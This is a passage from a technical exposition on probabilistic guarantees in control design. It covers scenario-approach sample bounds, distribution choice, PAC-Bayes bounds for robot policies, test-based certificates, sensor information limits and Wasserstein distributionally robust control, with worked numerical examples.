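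A designer can instead test one controller at a time, redesign it if it fails, and draw fresh samples for each attempt. One scheme that Alamo and colleagues discuss assigns a fraction 6/(π²k²) of δ to attempt k. These fractions add up to 1 over all attempts, so the total risk of accepting a bad controller stays below δ. The first attempt needs 741 samples and the tenth needs 1,202.

### Designing against sampled plants

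Dividing δ among the candidates does not work when the design variables are continuous, because there are infinitely many candidates. Calafiore and Campi solved this for convex problems in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006).

Let x be a list of n design variables. The robust problem is to minimize a linear cost cᵀx subject to f(x, G) ≤ 0 for every plant G in the family. An infinite family gives infinitely many constraints. In the *scenario approach*, the designer draws N plants from D, keeps only their constraints, and solves the resulting problem with standard software.

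Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the guarantee in this form. *If*

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n),

*then with probability at least 1 − δ, the solution violates the constraint for at most a fraction ε of the plants under D.*

The theorem requires f to be convex in x for each fixed plant, and the draws to be independent. Alamo and colleagues also list two technical assumptions, that the sampled problem always has a solution and that the solution is unique. A tie-breaking rule ensures uniqueness. The theorem doesn't restrict how f depends on the plant, so f can depend on any number of uncertain parameters in any way, including through products and sines.

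The bound contains n because, in a convex problem with n variables, at most n of the sampled constraints determine the solution. The designer could drop the rest without changing it. Each set of n draws thus defines one candidate, and the other N − n draws test it. A candidate that violates more than a fraction ε of the constraints passes those tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−n), and the number of possible sets is finite. A more careful count gives a sharper condition,

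Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws from N. With n = 1, this is the no-failures rule.

Campi and colleagues work through a design for the plant

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + c₁w(t) + c₂w(t−1),

where w is a random disturbance that a sensor measures. The controller u(t) = k₁w(t) + k₂w(t−1) tries to cancel the disturbance. The four coefficients depend on two uncertain parameters through squares, sines and an exponential. The goal is the smallest h such that the variance of y stays below h for every plant. For a fixed plant the variance is a convex quadratic function of k₁ and k₂, so the theorem applies with n = 3, counting h.

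For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives N = 5,206. The solver returned k₁ = −0.50, k₂ = −0.53 and h = 1.16, so the variance is at most 1.16 for at least 99% of the plants, except with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The best controller for the nominal plant cancels the disturbance completely on that plant, but its variance reaches about 5 elsewhere in the family. The scenario controller does worse on the nominal plant, where its variance is about 0.1.

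Fewer than 5,206 samples are enough. A formula from Alamo and colleagues gives 3,463, and solving the sharper condition numerically gives about 2,900. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) aims to reduce the number further. In the formula that gives 5,206, lowering δ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ adds only about 4,600 samples, whereas lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies the total by ten. The same formula gives 24,606 samples for a design with 100 variables.

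Convexity is the most restrictive assumption, because stability is generally not a convex condition on the gains of a feedback controller. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) points to bounds from statistical learning theory that don't require convexity and apply to every design that satisfies the sampled constraints, not only the optimal one. Testing a finished controller on fresh samples doesn't require convexity either.

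The approach is still in use. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses it to make a predictive controller robust, and *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses it to certify the safety of stochastic systems whose equations the designer doesn't know.

### A failure in one corner

A loop with ten independent, uniformly distributed parameters might become unstable only when every parameter is in the top tenth of its range. The probability of instability, P, is then 10⁻¹⁰. A million random draws have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a failure, so they will almost certainly all pass. If they do, the designer can correctly say with 99.9% confidence that P is below seven in a million. A worst-case test would still reject the loop, because some parameter values within the allowed ranges make it unstable.

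Sampling would take about 30 billion draws to have a 95% chance of finding this failure. Testing every combination of extreme values finds it in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 calculations. Stengel and Ryan note that testing the extremes gives a conservative answer if the real part of the rightmost pole always moves in the same direction as each parameter increases. Without that property, the failure could lie inside the box of possible parameter values, where testing the corners would miss it too. An upper bound on μ would cover the whole box.

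*Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?* (Polyak and Shcherbakov, 2016) shows that the difficulty arises even for very simple functions. The sum of ten parameters, each between −1 and 1, has a maximum of 10, but the best of a million random draws averaged only 7.85. Getting within 10% of the maximum with 95% probability would take about 11 billion draws. If the function depends on only one of the parameters, 59 draws are enough.

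The number of parameters doesn't affect how many samples it takes to bound P, but it can greatly affect how many it takes to find the worst plant. With few parameters, sampling can often do both. When NASA sampled the frequency and damping of the resonance in the notch-filter example, some of the random plants were unstable. The μ test also gave the size of the smallest parameter error that causes instability, which sampling gives only roughly.

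### Where the distribution comes from

Campi and colleagues let the distribution D describe either how often each plant occurs or how much importance the designer attaches to it. In the second case, a violation probability of 1% means that the plants violating the specification carry 1% of the total importance, not that one machine in a hundred will fail.

A manufacturer with measurements from thousands of parts can estimate D. But the designer often knows only the tolerances and has to assume a D, and that choice affects the answer. Lagoa and Barmish give the example of a mass on a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The mass's average response to a slowly varying force is 2.31 if the stiffness is uniformly distributed over that range, but 2.00 if it clusters tightly around 0.5.

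Many engineers use the uniform distribution by default. In *The uniform distribution* (1997), Barmish and Lagoa showed that this choice is cautious in a large class of cases. They assume that the parameters are independent, that positive and negative deviations from nominal are equally likely, and that larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones. If the set of parameter values that meet the specification is also convex and symmetric about the nominal point, no distribution that satisfies these assumptions gives a lower probability of meeting the specification than the uniform one.

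This holds because every density in the class is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals centred on the nominal value. Narrowing such an interval moves probability towards the centre of the good set, so it never lowers the chance of landing in that set.

For the polynomial with r = 0.03, the set of stable coefficients need not be convex. Lagoa and Barmish therefore used a stricter condition that defines a convex, symmetric set, and found that the probability of stability is at least 0.9969 for every distribution in the class. They raised this lower bound to 0.99936 by combining sampling with a worst-case test. For each draw, they applied Kharitonov's theorem to the box between the nominal point and the draw, and counted the draw as a success only if every polynomial in the box was stable.

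When the good set has the wrong shape, the uniform distribution can give too high a probability of success. Lagoa and Barmish study an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors and a limit on the output voltage. Sampling uniformly over the full tolerances gives a 69% chance of staying within the limit. Sampling uniformly from narrower intervals, which their class of distributions also allows, gives only 49%. The nominal values lie close to a region where the circuit fails, so manufacturing the capacitors to tighter tolerances would make failure more likely.

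*Worst-case properties of the uniform distribution and randomized algorithms for robustness analysis* (1998) also addresses the question of which distribution is reasonable, using two other worst-case criteria.

Independence matters even more than the shape of each distribution. In the ten-parameter example, suppose all ten values depend on temperature and rise together. Each parameter is still uniform over its own range, but whenever one is in the top tenth, so are the others. P is then 10%, a billion times its value when the parameters are independent. Measuring each component separately would not reveal that they vary together.

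### Whether a worst-case design covers the worst case

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, dispute that a worst-case design is the safer option, because the real plant may lie outside the assumed family. In the linear model of a draining water tank, one coefficient is proportional to 1/√H, where H is the water level. The coefficient grows without limit as the tank empties, so no bounded interval covers every level. They also prove that for any fixed linear controller of the usual kind, some parameter value outside the assumed bounds makes the loop unstable.

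The main example is the plant q/(s − p), with nominal values p = −10 and q = 20. The designer assumes that each parameter is within 17 of its nominal value. Controller A, 30/(s + 10), stabilizes every plant in this family, while controller B, a constant gain of 2, fails to stabilize 0.02% of them. But p and q are actually normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, and 9% of plants fall outside the assumed family. Over this distribution, controller A, the worst-case choice, fails for 2.3% of plants and controller B for only 0.02%, a ratio of 112. Controller A fails whenever p exceeds 10, which is just beyond the assumed limit of 7, while controller B works for any p below 2q.

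This result depends on a poor choice of family. The assumed range covers 3.4 standard deviations of q but only 1.7 of p. If the designer had scaled both ranges to the actual spreads, the worst-case test would have favoured B, which stabilizes every plant within 2.5 standard deviations of nominal, while A does so only within 2. The example therefore doesn't count against worst-case design with a well-chosen family, but it shows that choosing the family well can require statistical knowledge. This weakens the objection that only the probabilistic approach depends on such knowledge.

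*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) recommends comparing controllers by how the probability of stability changes as the family of plants grows, because a single margin can rank two controllers in the wrong order. Plotting this probability against the family's size would also help a designer who isn't sure how large the family should be.

### When something steers the plant

P is a probability over plants drawn at random. This model suits a parameter that is set once, during manufacturing, such as a component's resistance. If P is 10⁻¹⁰ and the distribution is right, a factory could make a million machines and expect none to fail.

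When a parameter keeps changing, what matters is the chance that it ever reaches the failure region. If the ten parameters in the corner example took new independent values every second, a single machine would have a 0.3% chance of failing within a year, and a fleet of 1,000 machines would have about a 96% chance of at least one failure in that time.

Wear can be worse, because it tends to push parameters in one direction. If all ten rise with age, every machine eventually enters the corner, however small the corner is. A robustly stable loop doesn't have this problem as long as the parameters stay within the family and drift slowly. (Fast changes can destabilize a loop that is stable for every fixed plant.)

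A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under random draws from D gives no protection against an opponent who can influence the parameters, for example by choosing the load or heating a component. The opponent needs only one bad combination and can search for it with the same worst-case methods that the designer decided not to use.

Supporters of the scenario approach accept part of this argument. *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) recommends deterministic methods where the problem is convex in the uncertainty, especially if the application needs a deterministic guarantee. Many problems lack this structure, and it may not be possible to compute the exact worst case for them.

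A designer can also treat some parameters as random and test the others for the worst case. Suppose manufacturing fixes eight of the ten parameters, while wear or an opponent can move the other two. The designer draws the eight at random and, for each draw, runs a worst-case test over the other two, counting a failure if any combination destabilizes the loop. If 688 draws produce no failures, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99% of the machines are stable for every allowed value of the two movable parameters. Each worst-case test involves only two parameters, so it is much easier than a test over all ten.

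## Guarantees for environments not yet seen

To sample plants, a designer needs a list of uncertain parameters and a distribution for them. Neither exists for the rooms that a delivery robot will enter or the objects that a warehouse arm will pick up, because no short list of numbers describes a room and nobody can specify how often each kind of room occurs. But a designer can collect examples, such as a thousand scanned rooms or two thousand digital models of household objects.

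Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat such a collection as a sample from an unknown distribution D over environments. A *rollout* is one run of a policy π in an environment E for a fixed time, and its cost C(π, E) lies between 0 and 1. A common choice is 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's *expected cost*, C_D(π), is the mean of C(π, E) over all the environments that D can produce, weighted by their probabilities. The designer can't compute this mean without knowing D, but can run the policy in N training environments, in a simulator or on the robot itself, and compute the *training cost*

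C_S(π) = [C(π, E₁) + … + C(π, E_N)]/N.

If the designer fixed the policy before seeing these environments, C_S(π) would be an unbiased estimate of C_D(π), and the sampling rules for plants would apply unchanged. Usually the designer uses the same environments to choose the policy. A policy with enough adjustable parameters can succeed in all thousand rooms by exploiting their peculiarities and then fail in the next one. For a neural network, the designer can't divide δ among the candidates, because the design problem is continuous, or use the scenario approach, because the problem is not convex.

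### Environments as training examples

Machine learning has the same difficulty. In *supervised learning*, a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them, and its users want to know how often it will mislabel new photographs. Majumdar and colleagues showed that theorems about this question also apply to control if one replaces the terms as follows.

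| Supervised learning | Control |
|---|---|
| Example | Environment |
| Predictor, which maps an example to a label | Policy, which maps an environment to the robot's trajectory in it |
| Loss on one example | Cost of one rollout |

The reduction works because it treats a whole rollout as a single prediction. Successive moments of a rollout depend strongly on one another, but the theorems only need the examples to be independent, and here each example is an environment. The robot's dynamics can be nonlinear or discontinuous, and its sensor can be a camera, because the reduction treats everything between the environment and the cost as one function with values between 0 and 1.

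Independence between environments is still a demanding condition. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, explain that robot data often violate it because a robot's motion determines what it observes next, parts wear out, and terrain changes. If a robot scans 1,000 rooms in only ten buildings, rooms in the same building will resemble one another, so a calculation with N = 1,000 will overstate the guarantee.

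### The PAC-Bayes bound

The theorem that Majumdar and colleagues carry over belongs to *PAC-Bayes* theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It concerns a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Before seeing any training environment, the designer fixes a *prior* distribution P₀. Afterwards the designer chooses a *posterior* distribution P by any method at all, which need not involve Bayes' rule. The robot draws its policy from P, and C_D(P) and C_S(P) are the expected and training costs averaged over this draw. *With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments, every P satisfies*

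C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

KL(P‖P₀) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average under P of the logarithm of P/P₀. It measures how far P has moved from the prior P₀. If P₀ gives equal weight to 50 policies and the designer settles on one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. For a neural network whose weights have normal distributions with variance 0.01 under both P₀ and P, shifting the mean of one weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the divergence. The term ln(2√N/δ) grows as the required confidence rises, but very slowly as δ shrinks.

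With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a divergence of 10, the logarithm is 8.75 and the square root is √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.10. If the robot collides in 5% of its training runs, its average collision rate in new environments is therefore at most about 15%. A divergence of 100 would add 0.23 instead of 0.10, and a divergence of 1,000 would add 0.71, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

The square-root form is easy to minimize but loose when the training cost is small. It follows from a sharper inequality,

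kl(C_S(P)‖C_D(P)) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N,

where kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). In the same example, the sharper inequality limits the expected cost to 10.4%, and if the robot never collided in training, to 1.9%. Majumdar and colleagues choose P by minimizing the simpler bound and then report the sharper one.

The proof follows a pattern that Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, describe as common to many PAC-Bayes results. For any one policy, the average of e^(N·kl(C_S‖C_D)) over random training samples is at most 2√N. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so averaging over P₀ as well leaves this limit unchanged. By Markov's inequality, the average over P₀ is then at most 2√N/δ for all but a fraction δ of samples. Now replace P₀ by P. For any function f of the policy,

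average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(average of e^f under P₀).

Setting f = N·kl(C_S‖C_D) and using the convexity of kl gives the sharper inequality. The proof introduces the posterior P only after applying Markov's inequality over the random sample, so the bound holds for all posteriors at once, including the one that minimizes it.

### What the bound covers

The theorem bounds an average over D, so it guarantees nothing about any particular room. With a bound of 0.12, a robot could still collide every time in 12% of rooms, perhaps all those with glass doors, and never in the others.

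The confidence 1 − δ is over the random draw of the training sample. With δ = 0.01, up to one sample in a hundred may be unrepresentative enough to make the bound false, and the designer can't tell from the sample whether this has happened. The guarantee also stops applying if the new environments come from a different distribution, unless the designer accounts for the shift.

The cost must have a known upper limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that typical reinforcement-learning problems violate both basic assumptions, bounded losses and independent data. Counting a collision as 0 or 1 keeps the loss bounded, but using repair costs with no upper limit does not.

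The bound applies to a policy drawn at random from P. If the designer narrows P to a single neural network and P₀ is a normal distribution over weights, the divergence becomes infinite. Majumdar and colleagues note that a deterministic policy may be better when safety is critical, and leave guarantees for such policies to future work.

### Obstacles, objects and a drone

The main experiment simulates a ground robot that drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measures 20 distances, and the policy turns the robot away from nearby obstacles. The designer chooses a distribution over 50 versions of this policy, which differ in how strongly they react to obstacles in each direction. The loss is 1 if the robot hits something within five seconds. A variant replaces the 50 versions with a policy that has ten continuous parameters.

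In the grasping experiment, a neural network takes a depth image of an object and chooses where and at what angle a simulated arm should grip it. The prior favours grips near the object's centre. The cost is 0 if the arm lifts the object more than two centimetres and 1 otherwise. The objects come from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 digital models.

| Task | Training environments | Bound on expected cost (99% confidence) | Measured cost in new environments |
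|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Obstacles, ten continuous parameters | 100 | 0.224 | 0.075 |
| Grasping | 2,000 | 0.294 | 0.180 |

Increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 hardly improved the robot's driving but nearly halved the bound. With 100 environments, the continuous policy drove better than the mixture of 50 but had a weaker guarantee. The grasping policy had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same architecture trained without the divergence term succeeded on about 78%, so in this comparison the term improved the policy as well as making a guarantee possible.

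Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone through real obstacles. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. Twenty flights are too few to check the guarantee, since 18 successes are compatible with any true rate from about 68% to 99%. The drone had no depth sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested the model of the drone's motion but not the model of the sensor.

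### A worst case inside an average

Wind can make such a guarantee false even if the obstacles don't change. A designer could include wind in the environment, but would then need training samples with the right distribution of wind. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer, 2021) instead treats the wind as a worst case and the obstacles as random.

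The method starts with a small library of manoeuvres, such as "change to the left lane", each with a feedback controller that keeps the vehicle near a planned path. For each manoeuvre, software computes a *funnel*, a region of states guaranteed to contain the vehicle at each moment as long as the disturbance stays within its stated limits. The planner may follow one manoeuvre with another only if the end of the first funnel lies inside the start of the second. A learned policy chooses the next manoeuvre based on the surroundings.

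During training, a manoeuvre counts as a collision if any part of its funnel touches an obstacle. The cost of a sequence of funnels is therefore at least as high as the cost of flying or driving the same sequence under any allowed disturbance. Gurgen and colleagues apply the PAC-Bayes bound to the funnel cost, which limits the average cost over environments even under the worst allowed disturbance in each one.

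The car moves at 10 metres per second through slower traffic on a five-lane highway and attempts ten manoeuvres. The drone, guided by depth images, attempts 14 manoeuvres among 50 obstacles. Each bound uses 4,000 simulated environments and holds with 99% confidence.

| Planner | Bound on cost | Measured cost, no disturbance | Measured cost with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained with funnels | 16.2% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
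| Car, trained without funnels | 16.7% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Drone, trained with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

For the car trained without funnels, the disturbance raised the measured cost above the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound for that planner covered only undisturbed driving.

Gurgen and colleagues wrongly interpret the car's bound as success in at least 83.8% of new environments. The cost of a run is the fraction of manoeuvres that the vehicle fails to complete. A car that crashed during its last manoeuvre in every environment would never finish a run, but its average cost would be 10%, well within the bound.

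The proof also has a gap, because a disturbance moves the vehicle slightly and changes what its sensors detect, so the policy may choose a different manoeuvre from the one it chose in training. Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the funnels keep the vehicle close enough to its planned path for the effect to be small. Their simulations support this argument for random disturbances. A worst-case guarantee would need a proof that the choice stays the same, or a training cost that covers every choice the disturbance could cause.

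### Testing a fixed policy

More simply, a designer who can spare some environments can train a policy by any method, freeze it, and test it in environments not used in training. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact upper limit on the failure probability. (With no failures, this is the no-failures rule for sampled plants.) The limit has no divergence term, so the policy can be deterministic and have billions of parameters.

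In the grasping experiment, 180 failures on 1,000 new objects imply with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 21%, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 29.4%. For the ground robot, the bounds from testing and PAC-Bayes are closer. If nine of 100 new environments produce a collision, the testing bound on the collision rate is about 18%, almost the same as the PAC-Bayes bound from 100 training environments. If 88 of 1,000 do, the testing bound is 11%, compared with a PAC-Bayes bound of 12%.

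Environments used for testing cannot also be used to improve the policy. Foong and colleagues asked whether PAC-Bayes gives tighter guarantees than testing when data are scarce enough for this to matter. On simple classification problems with 30 to 60 examples, they optimized the prior, the learning algorithm and the bound itself to make the PAC-Bayes guarantees as tight as possible. These roughly matched a popular approximation to the binomial limit, but the exact limit was tighter.

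Testing is therefore the better choice when new environments are easy to generate, as in a simulator, or when the policy is a large network someone else trained. PAC-Bayes is worth considering when each environment is hard to obtain and the designer has a good prior. It lets the designer train on all the data and compare any number of posteriors without collecting more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar conclusion from simpler decision problems, where PAC-Bayes helped most when there were many possible policies but the good ones lay close together.

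The methods can also be combined. Gurgen and colleagues trained their network on a separate set of environments, drew 40 versions of it, and used the 4,000 remaining environments to choose a distribution over those 40. The divergence was therefore at most ln 40, or about 3.7, however many weights the network had. This is close to testing, with a small term added to the bound to account for choosing among 40 candidates.

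Some recent work keeps the PAC-Bayes formula for training but gives up the guarantee. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the formula to the training of diffusion policies, which generate a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. The paper reports higher success rates in manipulation tasks, especially with few demonstrations. But the method multiplies the divergence by a small factor (0.0001 in one task), uses a loss with no upper limit, and runs the robot with the mean weights instead of randomly drawn ones. Each of these changes breaks a condition of the theorem. Even a valid bound would limit the error in predicting noise on new demonstrations, not the robot's failure rate.

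### Certificates from 2026

Testing a robot with one rollout per environment doesn't show whether it fails occasionally everywhere or always fails in a few places. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by running a fixed policy many times in each sampled task, where a *task* is an environment together with its goal. Their guarantee has the form "with 99% confidence, the policy's average performance reaches the threshold B in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks".

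The designer sees only some of the tasks and only some rollouts in each, so there are two kinds of uncertainty. For each task, the method first computes a lower limit on average performance that is wrong with probability at most β. With β = 0.0001, for example, 1,000 successes in 1,000 rollouts give a lower limit of 99.1%. The method then counts the tasks whose lower limits fall below B and allows for the chance that a few of the other limits are wrong. By its formula, if the lower limits of all 200 sampled tasks exceed B, the policy meets the threshold in at least about 93% of new tasks. If the designer knew the performance in each task exactly, the figure would be about 98%.

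Schnitzer and colleagues applied this method to simulated running robots with varying mass and size, and to a robot that follows written logical instructions about which zones to visit and avoid. The certified curves stayed below the success rates estimated from ten million trajectories per environment, and were closest to those rates at high safety levels. The method doesn't use a model of the tasks, so the number of samples it needs doesn't grow with the number of states.

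Such a certificate still permits individual failures. A robot that fails in 5% of its attempts at every task meets a 90% success threshold on all of them. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this suitable for a robot that works in one warehouse for months, but recommend a guarantee for a single attempt where one failure is unacceptable, as in medical decisions. A single-attempt guarantee can use only one rollout from each sampled task.

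In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) return to linear plants with every state measured. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to imitate LQR controllers for many different plants. It receives the recent states and the LQR weights Q and R, but not the plant's equations.

The LQR optimum is known exactly for each plant, so other controllers can be tested precisely against it. If the total cost includes what the LQR would incur from the final state onward, any other controller's extra cost equals a weighted sum of the squared differences between its actions and the LQR's. Bin Mohaya and colleagues computed this sum for each rollout and divided it by the optimal cost. For each of 28 benchmark systems, they took the largest value from 200 rollouts as a threshold, then counted how many of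 1,000 new rollouts exceeded it. Every rollout used new plant parameters within 10% of their nominal values, new weights and a new starting state.

For each system, the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 3.1%, with 95% confidence. The threshold is below 10% for 20 of the 28 systems, so a new rollout on any of these 20 has at least a 96.9% chance of a cost no more than 1.1 times the optimum.

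The results for some of the other eight systems are very poor. The threshold for the inverted pendulum is 11, which allows a cost of 12 times the optimum, and the worst of its 1,000 test rollouts had an excess of 62 times the optimal cost. The median excess was 4.4%, so an average or a typical run would not have revealed this. The 15 systems that the transformer was trained on account for 13 of the 20 good certificates. For the 13 unseen systems, Bin Mohaya and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network further on each one, so the results don't certify a single controller for all 28. The certificates also cover only 500 time steps.

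"Certificate" can also mean something weaker. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) trains a network to measure progress towards a goal, then counts how often an agent's behaviour on unseen tasks violates the conditions for steady progress. Agents with fewer violations solved more tasks. The count can help engineers rank agents and find where they go wrong, but it doesn't bound the probability of failure on a new task.

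### What a sensor allows

Training can't compensate for a sensor that doesn't supply the information the task requires. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive an upper bound on the average reward that any policy can achieve with a given sensor, regardless of the policy's size or how engineers obtained it.

Take a task with a single decision and a reward between 0 and 1. Let R₀ be the best average reward for a policy that ignores the sensor. Let I be the *mutual information* between the sensor's reading and the true state, a measure of how much the reading reveals. The best average reward R with the sensor then satisfies

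kl(R‖R₀) ≤ I,

with the same function kl as in the PAC-Bayes bound. If the reading were independent of the state, no policy could earn more than R₀ on average. The true joint distribution of readings and states differs from the independent one by a divergence of exactly I, and this limits how much the average reward can rise.

Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the gap is equally likely to be on either side. Without a sensor, it succeeds half the time. If a sensor reports the correct side 80% of the time, I is 0.193, and the largest R that satisfies the inequality is 0.8. The bound is exact here because the robot achieves 80% by going to the side the sensor reports. The bound also depends on the task. If the gap were almost always on the left, R₀ would be close to 1 and the robot could do well with a poor sensor.

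For tasks with several steps, the method applies the inequality repeatedly, working backwards from the last step. In a standard test problem, a robot that doesn't know its starting position on a row of five cells has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The moves "left, right, right" always reach the goal and earn an average of 3.425 over five steps. With a sensor that returns random readings, the computed upper bound is 3.5, so no policy can improve on that average by more than 0.075.

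A designer can also use the bound to prove that one sensor is better than another for a task, by computing the upper bound for the worse sensor and then finding a policy that exceeds it with the better one. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli mention the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone, but their examples are much simpler: the lava problem, catching a falling ball, and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. The method needs a probabilistic model of the sensor and a finite list of actions, and a camera in traffic is far harder to model than a noisy depth sensor.

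This limit applies to an average over D, while the limits from delay and unstable poles apply to each plant. A designer can compare it with a certificate for an existing policy. If tests guarantee a success rate of 88% and the sensor limits every policy to 90%, further training can add at most two percentage points. A larger improvement requires a better sensor or an easier task.

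## When the distribution is unknown or wrong

The guarantees for sampled plants and environments hold only if the robot works under the same distribution D that the samples came from. A designer with a few hundred samples doesn't know D exactly, and D can change after the robot leaves the laboratory. *Distributionally robust control* protects against every distribution close to the sampled one. *Domain randomization*, which is far more common in robotics, trains a policy in a simulator whose parameters vary randomly between runs, within ranges the designer chooses.

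A small example shows what is at stake. Take the plant

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t), with x(0) = 1,

where k is the controller's gain. In the data, a is 1 in 99% of runs and 2.5 in the other 1%. The loop is stable if a − k lies between −1 and 1, so any k between 1.5 and 2 stabilizes both plants. Suppose that the designer instead minimizes the average over runs of x(0)² + x(1)² + … + x(5)². The best gain is then about 1.34. With a = 1, the state shrinks to a third of its size at each step. With a = 2.5, it grows by 16% at each step and reaches about 2,000 after 50 steps. The sum ends at t = 5, when x is still only 2.1, and a 1% share of that cost is too small to outweigh better performance in the other 99% of runs.

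### Covering every distribution near the data

To cover nearby distributions, the designer needs a distance between distributions. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picturing each distribution as a pile of sand. The work of reshaping one pile into another depends on how much sand has to move and how far. The *Wasserstein distance* is the cost of the cheapest way to do it. In the version that most of the control results below use,

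W(D̂, Q) = min √(E‖ξ − ξ′‖²),

where ξ has the sampled distribution D̂, ξ′ has the other distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of matching the two. Raising the probability of a = 2.5 from 1% to 5% means moving 4% of the sand a distance of 1.5, so the distance is √(0.04 × 1.5²) = 0.3.

The *ambiguity set* contains every distribution within a radius ρ of the sampled one. The designer then solves

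min over K of max over Q with W(D̂, Q) ≤ ρ of J(K, Q),

where J(K, Q) is the average cost of controller K under Q. In the example, if the designer knows that a can only be 1 or 2.5, the most harmful distribution in the set is the one that makes 2.5 as likely as the radius allows.

| Radius ρ | Highest probability of a = 2.5 | Best gain k | Growth per step if a = 2.5 | Cost if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
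| 0 | 1% | 1.34 | × 1.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.43 | × 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | 8.1% | 1.54 | × 0.96 | 1.40 |
| 1.05 or more | 50% or more | 1.75 | × 0.75 | 2.21 |

At radius zero, the designer trusts the data completely. From a radius of about 0.32, the best gain stabilizes both plants. From 1.05 on, the best gain is the worst-case one, which minimizes the larger of the two plants' costs, and widening the set further doesn't change it. This protection nearly doubles the cost in the common case.

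The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the PAC-Bayes bound would be a poor substitute for the Wasserstein distance here, because it puts any distribution that gives weight to a plant missing from the sample infinitely far from the sample. In 100 draws there is a 37% chance that a = 2.5 never appears, and then no Kullback–Leibler ball around the data would include a distribution that gives that plant any weight.

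Most work on distributionally robust control applies the idea to disturbances instead of plants. If the disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case cost grows without limit as the radius ρ increases. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, it eventually grows as ρ² times the square of the largest gain from the disturbances to the weighted errors. A designer who picks a very large ρ therefore in effect minimizes that gain, which is H∞ design over a finite horizon.

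### The radius and its price

The radius should be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution, but no larger. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, give a radius that achieves this with confidence 1 − δ after N samples. For large N and d greater than 4, its main term is

(ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂N))^(1/d),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and d is the number of random quantities in a whole run, counting every disturbance and every sensor error at every time step. With ten such quantities, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many samples. The formula also requires extreme disturbances to be rarer than they are under a normal distribution.

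They then compare the resulting controller with the one that a designer who knew the true distribution would choose. The average quadratic cost depends on the distribution only through its covariance matrix, and the radius limits how far that matrix can be from the sampled one. If the set contains the true distribution, the robust controller's extra cost under it is at most a fraction

2α²ρ(2β + ρ)

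of the optimal cost. Here β² is the largest variance of the sampled disturbances in any direction, and 1/α² is the smallest variance of the true ones. If both are 1, the limit on the extra cost is 4% for ρ = 0.01, 42% for ρ = 0.1 and 600% for ρ = 1. The price is therefore roughly proportional to a small radius and grows with its square when the radius is large.

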